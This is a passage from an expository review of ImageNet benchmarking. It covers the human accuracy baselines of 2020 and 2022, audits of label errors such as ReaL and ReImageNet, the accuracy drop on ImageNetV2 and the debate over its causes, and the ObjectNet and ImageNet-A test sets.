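Five years later, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, testing five people, A to E, against a wide range of networks. All five were co-authors because, the team explained, it was hard to get anyone else to learn 1,000 classes and then label thousands of photographs.

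The researchers first made a new answer key that allowed several correct labels per photograph. Over three months, A, B and C reviewed every first guess that 72 networks had made on 40,683 photographs, marking 182,597 different guesses as correct or incorrect. About half of the photographs came from the ImageNet validation set and the rest from ImageNetV2, a test set that some of the same researchers had built in 2019 by repeating the original collection procedure. With the new key, the team could measure multi-label accuracy instead of top-5 accuracy.

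One reason for dropping the five-guess rule was that it can make fine distinctions trivial. ImageNet-1k has five classes of turtle, so a system that recognises a turtle can list all five and be sure of including the right one. The 72 networks' multi-label accuracy was lower than their top-5 accuracy by a median of 7.4 percentage points. Karpathy could have listed five turtles too, but the people tested in 2020 scored between 91.9% and 97.3% with one guess, while he had scored 94.9% with five. This is only weak evidence, because they had trained for longer and had a better answer key, but it suggests that the extra guesses helped networks more than they helped people.

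The training targeted Karpathy's three weaknesses. To learn to tell similar classes apart, the five practised on sets containing only dogs, insects or monkeys, and found out after each answer whether it was right. They wrote a 400-page guide with detailed entries for 431 classes, and a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience helped them with the breeds. They could find unfamiliar classes using a search box and a map of the WordNet hierarchy. They could also look at 100 example photographs per class instead of 13.

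The test began in December 2019. Each person labelled the same 2,000 photographs over four weeks, half from each set and shuffled together. The median time per photograph was 26 seconds, though some took up to 40 minutes, and the median total per person was 36 hours. Afterwards the team had to review the people's guesses too, because the answer key covered only classes that some network had proposed. The team mixed these guesses with network guesses and did not let anyone look up their own answers.

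The multi-label accuracies were:

| | All classes, ImageNet | All classes, ImageNetV2 | Objects only, ImageNet | Objects only, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
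| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

ResNet-50 is a residual network with 50 layers. FixRes, the best of the 72 networks, had been trained on a billion Instagram photographs as well as ImageNet.

Across all ImageNet classes, three of the five people scored higher than FixRes and two scored lower. Person E led FixRes by 18 photographs in 1,000 (p = 0.037, McNemar's test). Shankar and colleagues nevertheless describe the newest models as "on par" with their best annotator. Their caution is reasonable because E was the best of five people and FixRes the best of 72 networks on the same photographs, so luck helped to select both.

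The result was much clearer on ImageNet-1k's 590 classes of inanimate objects, where all five people beat every network in the table. Person A, who was 3.6 points behind FixRes overall, was 2 points ahead of it on objects. The best person made about five errors on the 590 object photographs from ImageNet, and FixRes made about 30. People lost most of their points on animals. All five people misclassified the same ten of the 2,000 photographs, which showed nine dogs and a monkey.

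The overall ranking of people and networks therefore depends on the organisers' choice of classes. The people would have had a larger lead in 2020 if the organisers had added fewer dog breeds in 2012, and FixRes might have been ahead if they had added more.

Shankar and colleagues also compared their five annotators with the networks of early 2015. All five people did better, by 3 to 9 points, so those networks were well behind people who had learned the task properly. This doesn't contradict the tie with Karpathy, because the annotators had trained for much longer and the scoring was different.

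The people scored well even without long deliberation. They typically labelled about three quarters of the photographs within a minute, and on the ImageNet photographs in that group they scored between 97.6% and 99.5%, compared with 96.2% for FixRes. They spent longer mostly on photographs they found hard and often got wrong anyway. Their accuracy barely changed between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while the networks lost between 5 and 8 points.

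The obvious weakness of the study is that the people tested had helped define the correct answers. A, B and C had seen the test photographs and their labels during the review, then stayed away from them for six months. D and E had not seen them, and both still beat FixRes. But all five had worked on the guide that defined the classes, and an equally careful outsider might have drawn some boundaries differently and lost points for it.

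### The networks that passed Person E

Two years later, networks passed the best of the five people. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined every remaining mistake made by two of the best models at the time. One was ViT-3B, a network with 3 billion weights that Google had first trained on a huge private collection of photographs. The other was Greedy Soups, which averages the weights of several trained versions of one network.

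Under the 2020 answer key, ViT-3B had a multi-label accuracy of 96.3% and 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed all of them. In 221 cases, ViT-3B had predicted a class that no earlier network had predicted for that photograph, so nobody had checked whether it was correct. The panel voted on each of these and discussed any disagreement. In one case, ViT-3B had classified a yellow car as a taxi. The panel identified the city from a landmark bridge in the background, then searched for that city's taxis and found the same model and style of number plate, which showed that the prediction was correct.

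By the end the panel had thrown out 298 of the 676 mistakes, because the network's answer was correct or unclear or the official label was faulty. That left 378 and raised ViT-3B's accuracy to 97.9%. Greedy Soups reached 98.6% after a similar review. To compare the networks with people, the team rescored Person E's old answers with the updated key, on the 1,000 ImageNet photographs from the 2020 test:

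| | All classes | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Person E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

ViT-3B leads Person E overall by only four photographs, which is too few to mean much. Greedy Soups leads by 12, with about 14 errors against Person E's 26. A paired test would give a p-value of about 0.06 if the two shared no errors, and a lower one if they shared some, so this lead is probably real. On objects, where humans had a large advantage in 2020, Person E is ahead of Greedy Soups by only about one photograph, effectively a tie.

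The review may have slightly favoured the networks. The panel re-examined only photographs that the networks had apparently got wrong, so it would have missed any error in the answer key that counted against Person E but not the networks. This effect should be limited, because Person E's answers had already been through the 2020 review.

The panel also judged how serious each remaining mistake was. About 40% of ViT-3B's were "major", meaning a person who understood the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. For example, it called a picture of pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Most of the mistakes (78%) involved similar-looking classes or an object that resembled a class on the list. In another 14%, the network seems to have relied on the surroundings, as when it answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer in view.

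The team used the major mistakes to build a small test, ImageNet-M, of 68 photographs that at least three of four strong models had got badly wrong. A newer model, CoCa, got 42 of them right after training on ImageNet. Scores on ImageNet-M are low partly because the team chose photographs that good networks had got wrong. If the photographs had been chosen because people got them wrong, many would show dogs. Still, the major mistakes show that a network can score higher on average than a trained person and make errors that the person would not.

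### What a fair human baseline needs

In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) adapted psychologists' long-standing rules for testing people to comparisons with machines. They recommend giving people and machines the same or closely matched trials, recruiting enough suitable people, running a pilot, and reporting how much the people differed from each other. They advise against testing members of the research team, who may have fixed ideas about how to do the task. They cite the ImageNet claim as one example of poor practice, because the Microsoft paper relied on a single annotator and gave no details of the human test, although the organisers' account does include them.

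The two main ImageNet tests compare as follows:

| | 2014 test | 2020 test |
|---|---|---|
| People | Karpathy and A2 | five |
| Members of the research team | Karpathy | all five |
| Practice | 500 and 100 photographs | targeted exercises, with a 400-page guide |
| Examples on hand per class | 13 | 100 |
| Photographs labelled | 1,500 and 258 | 2,000 each |
| Typical time per photograph | about 1 minute on average | median 26 seconds |
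| Guesses allowed | five | one |
| Answer counts as correct if | it includes the official label | it is any class in the picture |

The 2020 test is better in nearly every respect, but neither test used outsiders, and five people are still too few to describe people in general. Whom to recruit depends on the claim. Testing whether a network could replace a specialist requires specialists. Testing a claim about ordinary human vision requires ordinary people and a task they can do without memorising 1,000 class names, or the test will mostly measure how well they know the list.

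Cowley and colleagues applied their own advice to a task in which people and a network had to recognise a new kind of object from one example. They used computer-generated shapes that nobody could have seen before, and kept blurred reminders on the screen so that memory would matter less. They analysed results from 134 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. When the shapes were hard to tell apart, people identified the new kind 70.4% of the time and the network 36.7%. For kinds with five examples each, the network scored 79.6% and people 71.9%. Reporting only the second pair of figures could have given the impression that the network was better than people at learning new objects.

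Reports often give much less detail than this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both pictures and text. Only 49 give a human baseline, and of those, only one states the participants' time limit and only one states their screen resolution. Some newer reporting standards ask for more. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people they tested, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. It also asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why.

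### The newest comparisons

The comparison by Vasudevan and colleagues appears to be the latest to score people and networks on the same ImageNet photographs with the same answer key. Its human answers date from the winter of 2019–20. More recent work addresses the different question of how people compare with general-purpose AI models as annotators.

For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel 625 of the ImageNet classes. They then showed annotators photographs for which the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from the new label, along with several suggested answers whose sources were hidden. In about half of the difficult cases, the annotators replaced their label with GPT-4o's or added GPT-4o's to it.

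This falls short of a tie between GPT-4o and the annotators. When the annotators added a label, their original one had been correct but incomplete, so only the labels they replaced count as human errors. They were also judging disputes about their own team's work. The result does show that even careful, trained people miss things that a model can identify.

The same group has since extended the relabelling to the whole validation set. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) conclude that a language model alone does better than crowd workers who lack substantial training or expertise, and that people and models working together do better than either. They base this on their experience of the relabelling, not on a controlled test of accuracy. They also scored ten models against the new labels. The best, an image classifier called EVA-02, was 91.4% accurate,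 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 77.6% accurate. There is no human score to compare with these figures, and Person E's 97.4% cannot be used because it was measured against a different answer key.

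## Audits of the answer key

Every score in the last section, for both people and networks, depends on which answers count as correct. Most faults in the official labels come from how the organisers made them. They searched for photographs of a class, then had Mechanical Turk workers vote on whether each photograph showed it. A photograph could only get the label it was found under. The workers could answer yes or no but could not suggest another label, and nobody told them what the other 999 classes were.

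ImageNet's labeling process leaves four kinds of fault. Some labels are wrong. ImageNet-1k has 24 breeds of terrier, for instance, and a worker who cannot tell them apart will accept whatever breed the search engine suggested. Other photographs have several valid labels, but the workers checked only one. Some classes overlap. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, and so are "African elephant" and "tusker", which means any animal with tusks. Some photographs, such as those of domestic ferrets, have no valid class.

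### Relabelling the validation set

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) tested the workers' yes-or-no question. They took 10,000 validation photographs, ten per class, and collected about 14 possible labels for each from the official label and the predictions of ten networks. New workers answered the original question for each label. For nearly 40% of the photographs, they accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. When workers instead saw the leading candidates side by side and had to choose one per object, they accepted far fewer labels.

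Tsipras and colleagues found from the side-by-side answers that 2,156 of the 10,000 photographs contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object that did not match the official label. The networks' top-1 accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on photographs with several objects. This gap almost disappeared when the researchers accepted the name of any object in the picture, so most of it came from marking correct answers wrong.

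Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the whole validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. To keep the list of candidate labels short, they took proposals from only six networks, which together had proposed 97% of the labels that five computer vision experts gave to 256 photographs. Where all six networks agreed with the official label, the team kept it. Five paid raters checked the candidates for each of the other 24,889 photographs, and the team combined their votes using a statistical method that accounted for each rater's estimated reliability. The official label got an extra vote if it was an animal, because non-experts are poor judges of species.

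The result, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The team discarded the remaining 3,163, for which the procedure produced no label. The official label agreed with the new ones on 90.0% of the photographs the team kept.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known datasets for labeling mistakes. For ImageNet, they used a network's probabilities to pick out 5,440 validation photographs with doubtful labels. For each photograph, five workers then chose between the official label, the network's suggestion, both, or neither. They counted an error whenever fewer than three workers chose the official label alone, which gave 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. In 597 of these, most workers thought both labels applied, so the official label was incomplete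 rather than wrong.

The 5.8% is a minimum because the workers saw only photographs that the program had flagged. Experts later checked 1,934 photographs, about half of them unflagged, and found a fault in 16% of the unflagged ones. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimated that the true total was closer to 20%. More than half of the faults in the unflagged group were again cases where both labels applied. Excluding those cases, the experts' figures imply that the official label was wrong for roughly 9% of the validation set.

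### Disagreements about the classes

The audits often disagreed. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared the labels from earlier studies. More than one study had checked 57% of the validation photographs, but the studies gave identical labels for only 33% of the set. Each team had interpreted the classes in its own way, and some classes are very hard to interpret. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires with the sun's rays, but the photographs in that class show sunglasses, which also have their own class. "Tiger cat" should mean a striped domestic cat, but when Kisel and colleagues ran a network called OpenCLIP on that class's training photographs, it classified 24% of them as tigers.

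They found 151 classes with problems of this sort, in 48 groups. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 73.5% on these classes and 86.6% on the rest.

The labels are particularly weak for animals. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) examined the 269 classes of wild animals with help from ecologists, whom the dataset's makers had not consulted. Luccioni and Rolnick judged that 11.5% of these classes had no clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with others. Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel the validation photographs of four members of the weasel family. The official label was correct for 68% of the "mink" photographs, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% (one of 50) of "black-footed ferret". Most of the other photographs labelled "black-footed ferret" showed domestic ferrets. Beyer and colleagues gave official animal labels an extra vote, which probably left some mistakes like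 these uncorrected.

Another problem, which Vasudevan and colleagues had also found, is that 797 validation photographs appear in the training set too. These duplicates lower scores because all of them have different labels in the two sets, so a network that has memorised the training label gets the validation photograph wrong. If the labels matched, memorising them would raise scores instead. When Kisel and colleagues removed all the exact duplicates, the accuracy of one network, EfficientNetV2, rose from 85.6% to 86.6%.

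### ReImageNet and the 0.3% figure

The largest audit so far is ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues released in August 2026. Seven trained annotators worked through the validation set in groups of related classes. Before labelling a group, they studied its photographs and wrote a working definition of each class. They then drew a box around every object a viewer would notice straight away, using suggestions from several models. They consulted a website of expert-checked wildlife photographs to identify difficult species. They traced one picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which confirmed that the snake was a sidewinder, an American species that looks nearly the same.

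Their results divide the 50,000 photographs as follows.

| Valid classes in the photograph | Official label | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | valid | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One | wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several | valid | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several | wrong | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| None | wrong | 1,886 | 3.8% |

ImageNet's official label is wrong for about 12% of the photographs, including those that fit none of its classes. It is the only correct label for 57%.

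The 33.3% share of images with several labels depends partly on how thoroughly the annotators searched. Earlier audits put it between 11% and 22%. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but dropped the rule because annotators were zooming in on objects a few dozen pixels wide. The 12% figure may also change, because the annotators were not wildlife experts, the models' suggestions may have influenced them, and a second round of checks was still under way. However, the team preferred to rename a class when its photographs did not fit the name, so more labels would probably be wrong under the original definitions.

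In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues had found only five wrong labels in 1,500 test photographs, or 0.3%. At a rate of 12% there would have been about 180. The small sample can't explain such a large difference, and neither can the use of test rather than validation photographs, because the organisers had split the two sets at random from one pool. Nearly all of the difference must come from the standard for calling a label wrong. The 2014 check seems to have counted only labels that were plainly wrong to a careful non-specialist. Such a person would probably accept a domestic ferret as a "black-footed ferret", especially if the training examples of that class looked just like it.

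### Learning the labellers' habits

A network can raise its score by learning how the labels were made, without getting any better at recognising objects. Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a system would match the official label if it knew every valid label for a photograph and picked one at random. For photographs officially labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor and a keyboard, the result was 30%. Noisy Student, one of the best networks of 2020, matched the official label on 71% of them.

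A system can score higher without recognising objects any better, because the test photographs came from the same kinds of search as the training photographs. Tsipras and colleagues give the example of the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. Pictures from a search for "pickelhaube" often show a military uniform as well, but pictures from a search for "military uniform" rarely show a pickelhaube. Suppose 50 photographs contain both, and 45 of them are labelled "pickelhaube" because they came from the search for the helmet. A system that recognises both objects and names either one at random will get about 25 right. A system that recognises them equally well but always answers "pickelhaube" will get 45 right.

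A tendency to pick the most prominent object could explain only part of this advantage. It would beat random choice if the official label usually names that object. But in the 650 photographs where most people thought something else was the main object, networks still gave the official label much more often than random choice would.

Networks can also learn outright mistakes in the labels. When Beyer and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network for ten times as long as usual, its accuracy on the official labels barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.9%, but its accuracy on ReaL fell from 82.5% to 81.6%. They then removed the tenth of the training photographs whose labels looked doubtful and changed the training so that a network could give high scores to several classes at once. With both changes, the network trained for the longer time reached 78.5% on the official labels and 84.1% on ReaL.

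### What corrected labels do to the rankings

If a system has learned the labellers' habits, correcting the labels should help it less than it helps others. In March 2026, Kisel and colleagues compared accuracy under the original and corrected labels on the 31,250 validation photographs from their 625 relabelled classes, which exclude most wild animals. EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at 90%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, narrowing its gap with EVA-02 from 13.7 percentage points to 7.7.

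The team counted any answer as correct on the 1,345 photographs with no valid class. Excluding these photographs lowers both new scores slightly, to 81.6% for GPT-4o and 89.6% for EVA-02, so the gap is still only 8 points.

The same results allow an estimate of how often each system repeated a wrong label. Of the 2,972 photographs with a wrong official label and at least one valid class, EVA-02 gave the official label for about 1,800, or 61%, and GPT-4o for about 1,130, or 38%. These shares are rough, since the annotators later changed their minds about many photographs in this group. Still, GPT-4o had scored so far behind partly because it was marked wrong when it didn't repeat an incorrect label.

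Volkov and colleagues repeated the comparison on all 1,000 classes with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. This time they left out the photographs with no valid class.

| Model | Official labels | New labels | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 1st, unchanged |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 2nd, unchanged |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 3rd to 5th |
| SigLIP 2, giant version | 86.7% | 89.0% | 4th to 3rd |
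| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 5th to 7th |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | 6th to 4th |
| SigLIP | 84.9% | 87.9% | 7th to 6th |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 8th, unchanged |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 9th, unchanged |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% | 10th, unchanged |

The top two and bottom three models kept their ranks, but every model in between moved. The SigLIP models, which were trained on photographs paired with text instead of on ImageNet's labels, all moved up.

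GPT-5.4's 77.6% and GPT-4o's 82.4% came from different methods, so they don't show that GPT-5.4 is worse. GPT-4o could choose from a list of the class names, while GPT-5.4 had to answer in its own words, and a program then matched its answer to the nearest class. GPT-4o also scored 77.6% under the second method, on the 625 classes that exclude most of the wild animals.

ReImageNet's counts show how little a small difference near the top can mean. Take the 48,114 photographs with at least one valid class, and imagine a system that never gives a wrong answer under the new labels. Even if it always guesses which valid label is the official one, its accuracy on the official labels can be no higher than

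$$\frac{28{,}685 + 15{,}279}{48{,}114} \approx 91.4\%$$

A perfect system, meaning one that always gives a valid label, can score at most 91.4% on the official answer key. If it picks one of the valid labels at random, it will score only about 72%, so two perfect systems could be 19 points apart. EVA-02's official score of 91.3% is almost the maximum for a perfect system, although EVA-02 is wrong on 8.6% of the audited photographs under the new labels. Any system that scores above 91.4% must be repeating errors in the answer key.

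Already in 2020, Beyer and colleagues found that a one-point gain on the official labels went with a 0.86-point gain on ReaL among the weaker half of the networks they tested, but only a 0.51-point gain among the stronger half. Noisy Student led another network, BiT-L, by 0.83 points on the official labels but by only 0.01 points on ReaL. BiT-L may have had a small advantage on ReaL because it was one of the six networks that proposed candidate labels, and Noisy Student was not.

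The usual defence of the official labels is that they still rank systems in roughly the right order, which is true over a wide range of accuracies. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 networks before and after removing the errors they had found, and the ranking was largely unchanged. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) sorted the mistakes of 962 models by type, after allowing for overlapping classes and photographs with several valid labels. Models with higher top-1 accuracy also had a smaller share of severe mistakes. An improvement from 70% to 85% on the official labels is therefore good evidence of better recognition on photographs of this kind.

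The defence fails for systems with similar scores, as the middle of the table above shows, and for photographs whose labels are wrong. On the 1,428 photographs where Northcutt's workers agreed on a replacement label, a large network called NASNet ranked first of 34 systems by the official labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the patterns in the errors more closely. Their method may exaggerate the reversal, because a ResNet-50 helped pick out the doubtful photographs and suggested the new labels, which could favour similar networks.

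These faults affect the 2015 contest result less than they affect top-1 scores, because five guesses usually leave room for several objects or a few similar species. This is how Microsoft's networks could have an error of only 3.57% when about 12% of the labels are wrong. But the networks had trained on more than a million labels made in the same way, while Karpathy had 13 examples per class, so they were better able to guess which wrong label a photograph would have. The audits cannot show how much this advantage contributed to the networks' lead over him, because the audits relabelled the validation set and he was tested on the test set, whose labels are secret.

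## New photographs

The audits corrected the labels but kept the same photographs, so they cannot show how well networks classify new ones. By 2019, researchers had spent seven years choosing designs by their scores on the same 50,000 validation photographs. If some of those designs worked well only on those photographs, part of the improvement since 2012 would disappear on a new set.

### Repeating the original collection

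In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the ImageNet organisers' procedure as closely as they could. They modelled it on the validation set rather than the contest's secret test set because most published networks had been developed and tested on the validation set.

The team searched Flickr as ImageNet's documentation describes and took only pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers saw grids of 48 pictures beside a class definition and selected those that showed the class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included original validation photographs, so the team could measure their selection frequencies. For each class, it then drew ten new photographs with about the same spread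 of selection frequencies as the originals. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range. The team then checked the 10,000 photographs by hand and removed any with wrong labels.

Every network did worse on the new photographs, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet won the 2012 contest under the team name SuperVision. The last row of the table shows a method from before neural networks became dominant.

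| System | Top-1, original | Top-1, ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

The top-5 accuracy of the best network fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the 2013 contest winner on the original photographs.

To separate the possible causes, let $S$ be the old test set and $S'$ the new one. Let $D$ be the endless supply of photographs that the old procedure could have produced, and $D'$ the supply from the new procedure. If $L$ is a network's error rate, then

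$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The first bracket is overfitting to the old test set, which makes the error on $S$ lower than on other photographs of the same kind. The second is the difference in difficulty between the photographs the two procedures produce. The third is luck in drawing the new photographs, and with 10,000 of them it should rarely exceed one point. An 11-point drop must therefore come mostly from overfitting or from harder photographs.

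Overfitting should have affected the later networks most, because researchers had chosen them after many more rounds of testing. Suppose half of the 26.4 points that PNASNet gained over AlexNet came from fitting the old photographs. Its lead on the new ones would then be about 13 points, but it was 28.2. Across all the networks, the results lie close to a straight line:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

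Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, and the networks ranked in almost the same order on both. The progress since 2012 therefore carried over to new photographs.

The team found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where the slope was 1.7. This contradicted what most machine learning researchers would have expected, and Recht and colleagues could only suggest reasons for it. One is that researchers mostly test networks that resemble each other, which makes it less likely that one will suit the test set by luck. They also note that their argument does not rule out every kind of overfitting. If repeated testing had inflated all scores equally, early and late networks would drop by the same amount, and the slope would not show it.

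### The dispute over the drop

Recht and colleagues thought the new photographs were slightly harder. They had made three versions of ImageNetV2 from the same pool of Flickr pictures, changing only the rule for choosing among them:

| Rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
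| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing this rule moved the average accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. A network's score can therefore depend heavily on how readily crowd workers accepted the pictures. But the version on which networks scored lowest had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original pictures, which averaged 0.71. If selection frequency measures difficulty, that version should have been about as easy as the old test.

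Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select a picture. The Flickr pool contained many doubtful pictures, and some got high scores by luck and would probably have scored lower with more workers. The original photographs had already passed one round of voting, so their high scores were more likely to be deserved. As a result, a Flickr picture tended to be worse than an original with the same measured score.

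They also worked out the size of this effect in a simplified model, in which the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1. If $n$ workers judge each picture, the matched set is a mixture:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{original}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape of the Flickr curve. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, 71% of the new set resembles the originals and 29% resembles the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the share resembling the unfiltered pool falls to 9%.

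The real data fit this account. When 40 new workers judged each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching on the first study's data with five workers per picture instead of ten, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14. When they reweighted the new photographs to match the originals properly, the average drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remains even with 40 workers reduced it further, to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

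The correction also lowered the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09), so the finding that gains are larger on new photographs is doubtful. The results are still evidence against heavy overfitting, which would make gains on new photographs much smaller than one-for-one. Any inflation that affected all networks equally is probably also limited to about the unexplained 3.6 points.

A later paper, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), attributes the drop in accuracy to the scoring. The researchers tested 315 networks and found drops of roughly 6 to 14 points under the official labels. When they accepted any valid label, the drops ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 networks lost less than one point. They attribute this to the share of photographs with several valid labels, which they report as about 48% in ImageNetV2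 and 16% in the original set.

Those two percentages are hard to compare because they come from different labelling efforts. The figure for the original set uses the ReaL labels, which annotators chose from candidates proposed by six networks. The ImageNetV2 figure comes from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024), in which annotators chose from 20 suggestions per photograph. A longer list of suggestions tends to produce more labels, which makes it easier for a network to be right. When Volkov and colleagues searched the original photographs more thoroughly, they found several valid labels on 33% of them. Shankar and colleagues had used one method to label samples of both sets. Anzaku and colleagues quote their figures as 30.0% for the original and 34.4% for ImageNetV2.

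A four-point difference in the share of such photographs cannot explain most of the drop. FixRes still lost about six points when Shankar and colleagues counted any valid class as correct. Scoring probably accounts for some of the drop, but less than the 2024 comparison implies.

The trained people in the 2020 test, however, did about as well on the new photographs as on the old ones. The flaw in the matching explains how less typical pictures got into ImageNetV2, but it doesn't explain why those pictures were harder for networks and no harder for trained people. Even if the flaw caused the whole drop, the results would still show that the networks depended more than people did on how typical a photograph was.

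### ObjectNet

ImageNetV2 was meant to be as similar to ImageNet as possible, but other researchers built test sets that deliberately differ from ImageNet. People post photographs on Flickr to share them, so chairs on Flickr are usually upright and in rooms where one expects a chair. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with instructions that varied the objects' positions and surroundings.

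The team randomly assigned each picture one of four kinds of room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations. A worker might have to lay a chair on its side in a bathroom and photograph it from above. The phone's screen showed a box with marked faces, and the worker lined the object up with it. To avoid steering workers towards typical examples, the team described almost every object in words only. It collected 95,824 pictures from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. These cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

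Networks from AlexNet to PNASNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes, in both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. ResNet-152 had a top-1 accuracy of 29% on ObjectNet. Retraining its last layer on eight ObjectNet pictures per class raised this to 39%, and using 64 per class raised it only to 50%.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the three factors they controlled. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. But the team sorted the settings from best to worst within each class before averaging across classes, which inflates these differences. With only about 40 pictures of a class per room, sorting would produce a gap of more than ten points even if the room made no difference. The total drop does not depend on this breakdown.

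Part of the drop also arises because many of the pictures show a cluttered room, and the networks had to name one object in it. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the box. One network's accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Borji estimated that cropping recovers 10 to 15 points of the published drop, and that even on generous assumptions a gap of at least 15 points remains. Some ObjectNet pictures also have wrong labels or show objects that people cannot name, such as a tennis racket seen from an odd angle.

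The human score on ObjectNet is about 95%, from a preliminary test of seven people. They had to say which objects were in the scene, which is easier than guessing which one was labeled. But they scored more than 60 points above ResNet-152, a gap far too large for the wording of the task to explain.

### Photographs that fool a network, distortions and drawings

ImageNet-A tests networks on photographs that one kind of network has already got wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from Flickr and the wildlife website iNaturalist. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture and deleted the picture if either version got any crop right, or gave the right class a probability above 15%. Then they chose clear pictures by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, for example,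 the filter left 8,925, further sorting for variety left 1,452, and 80 went into the test.

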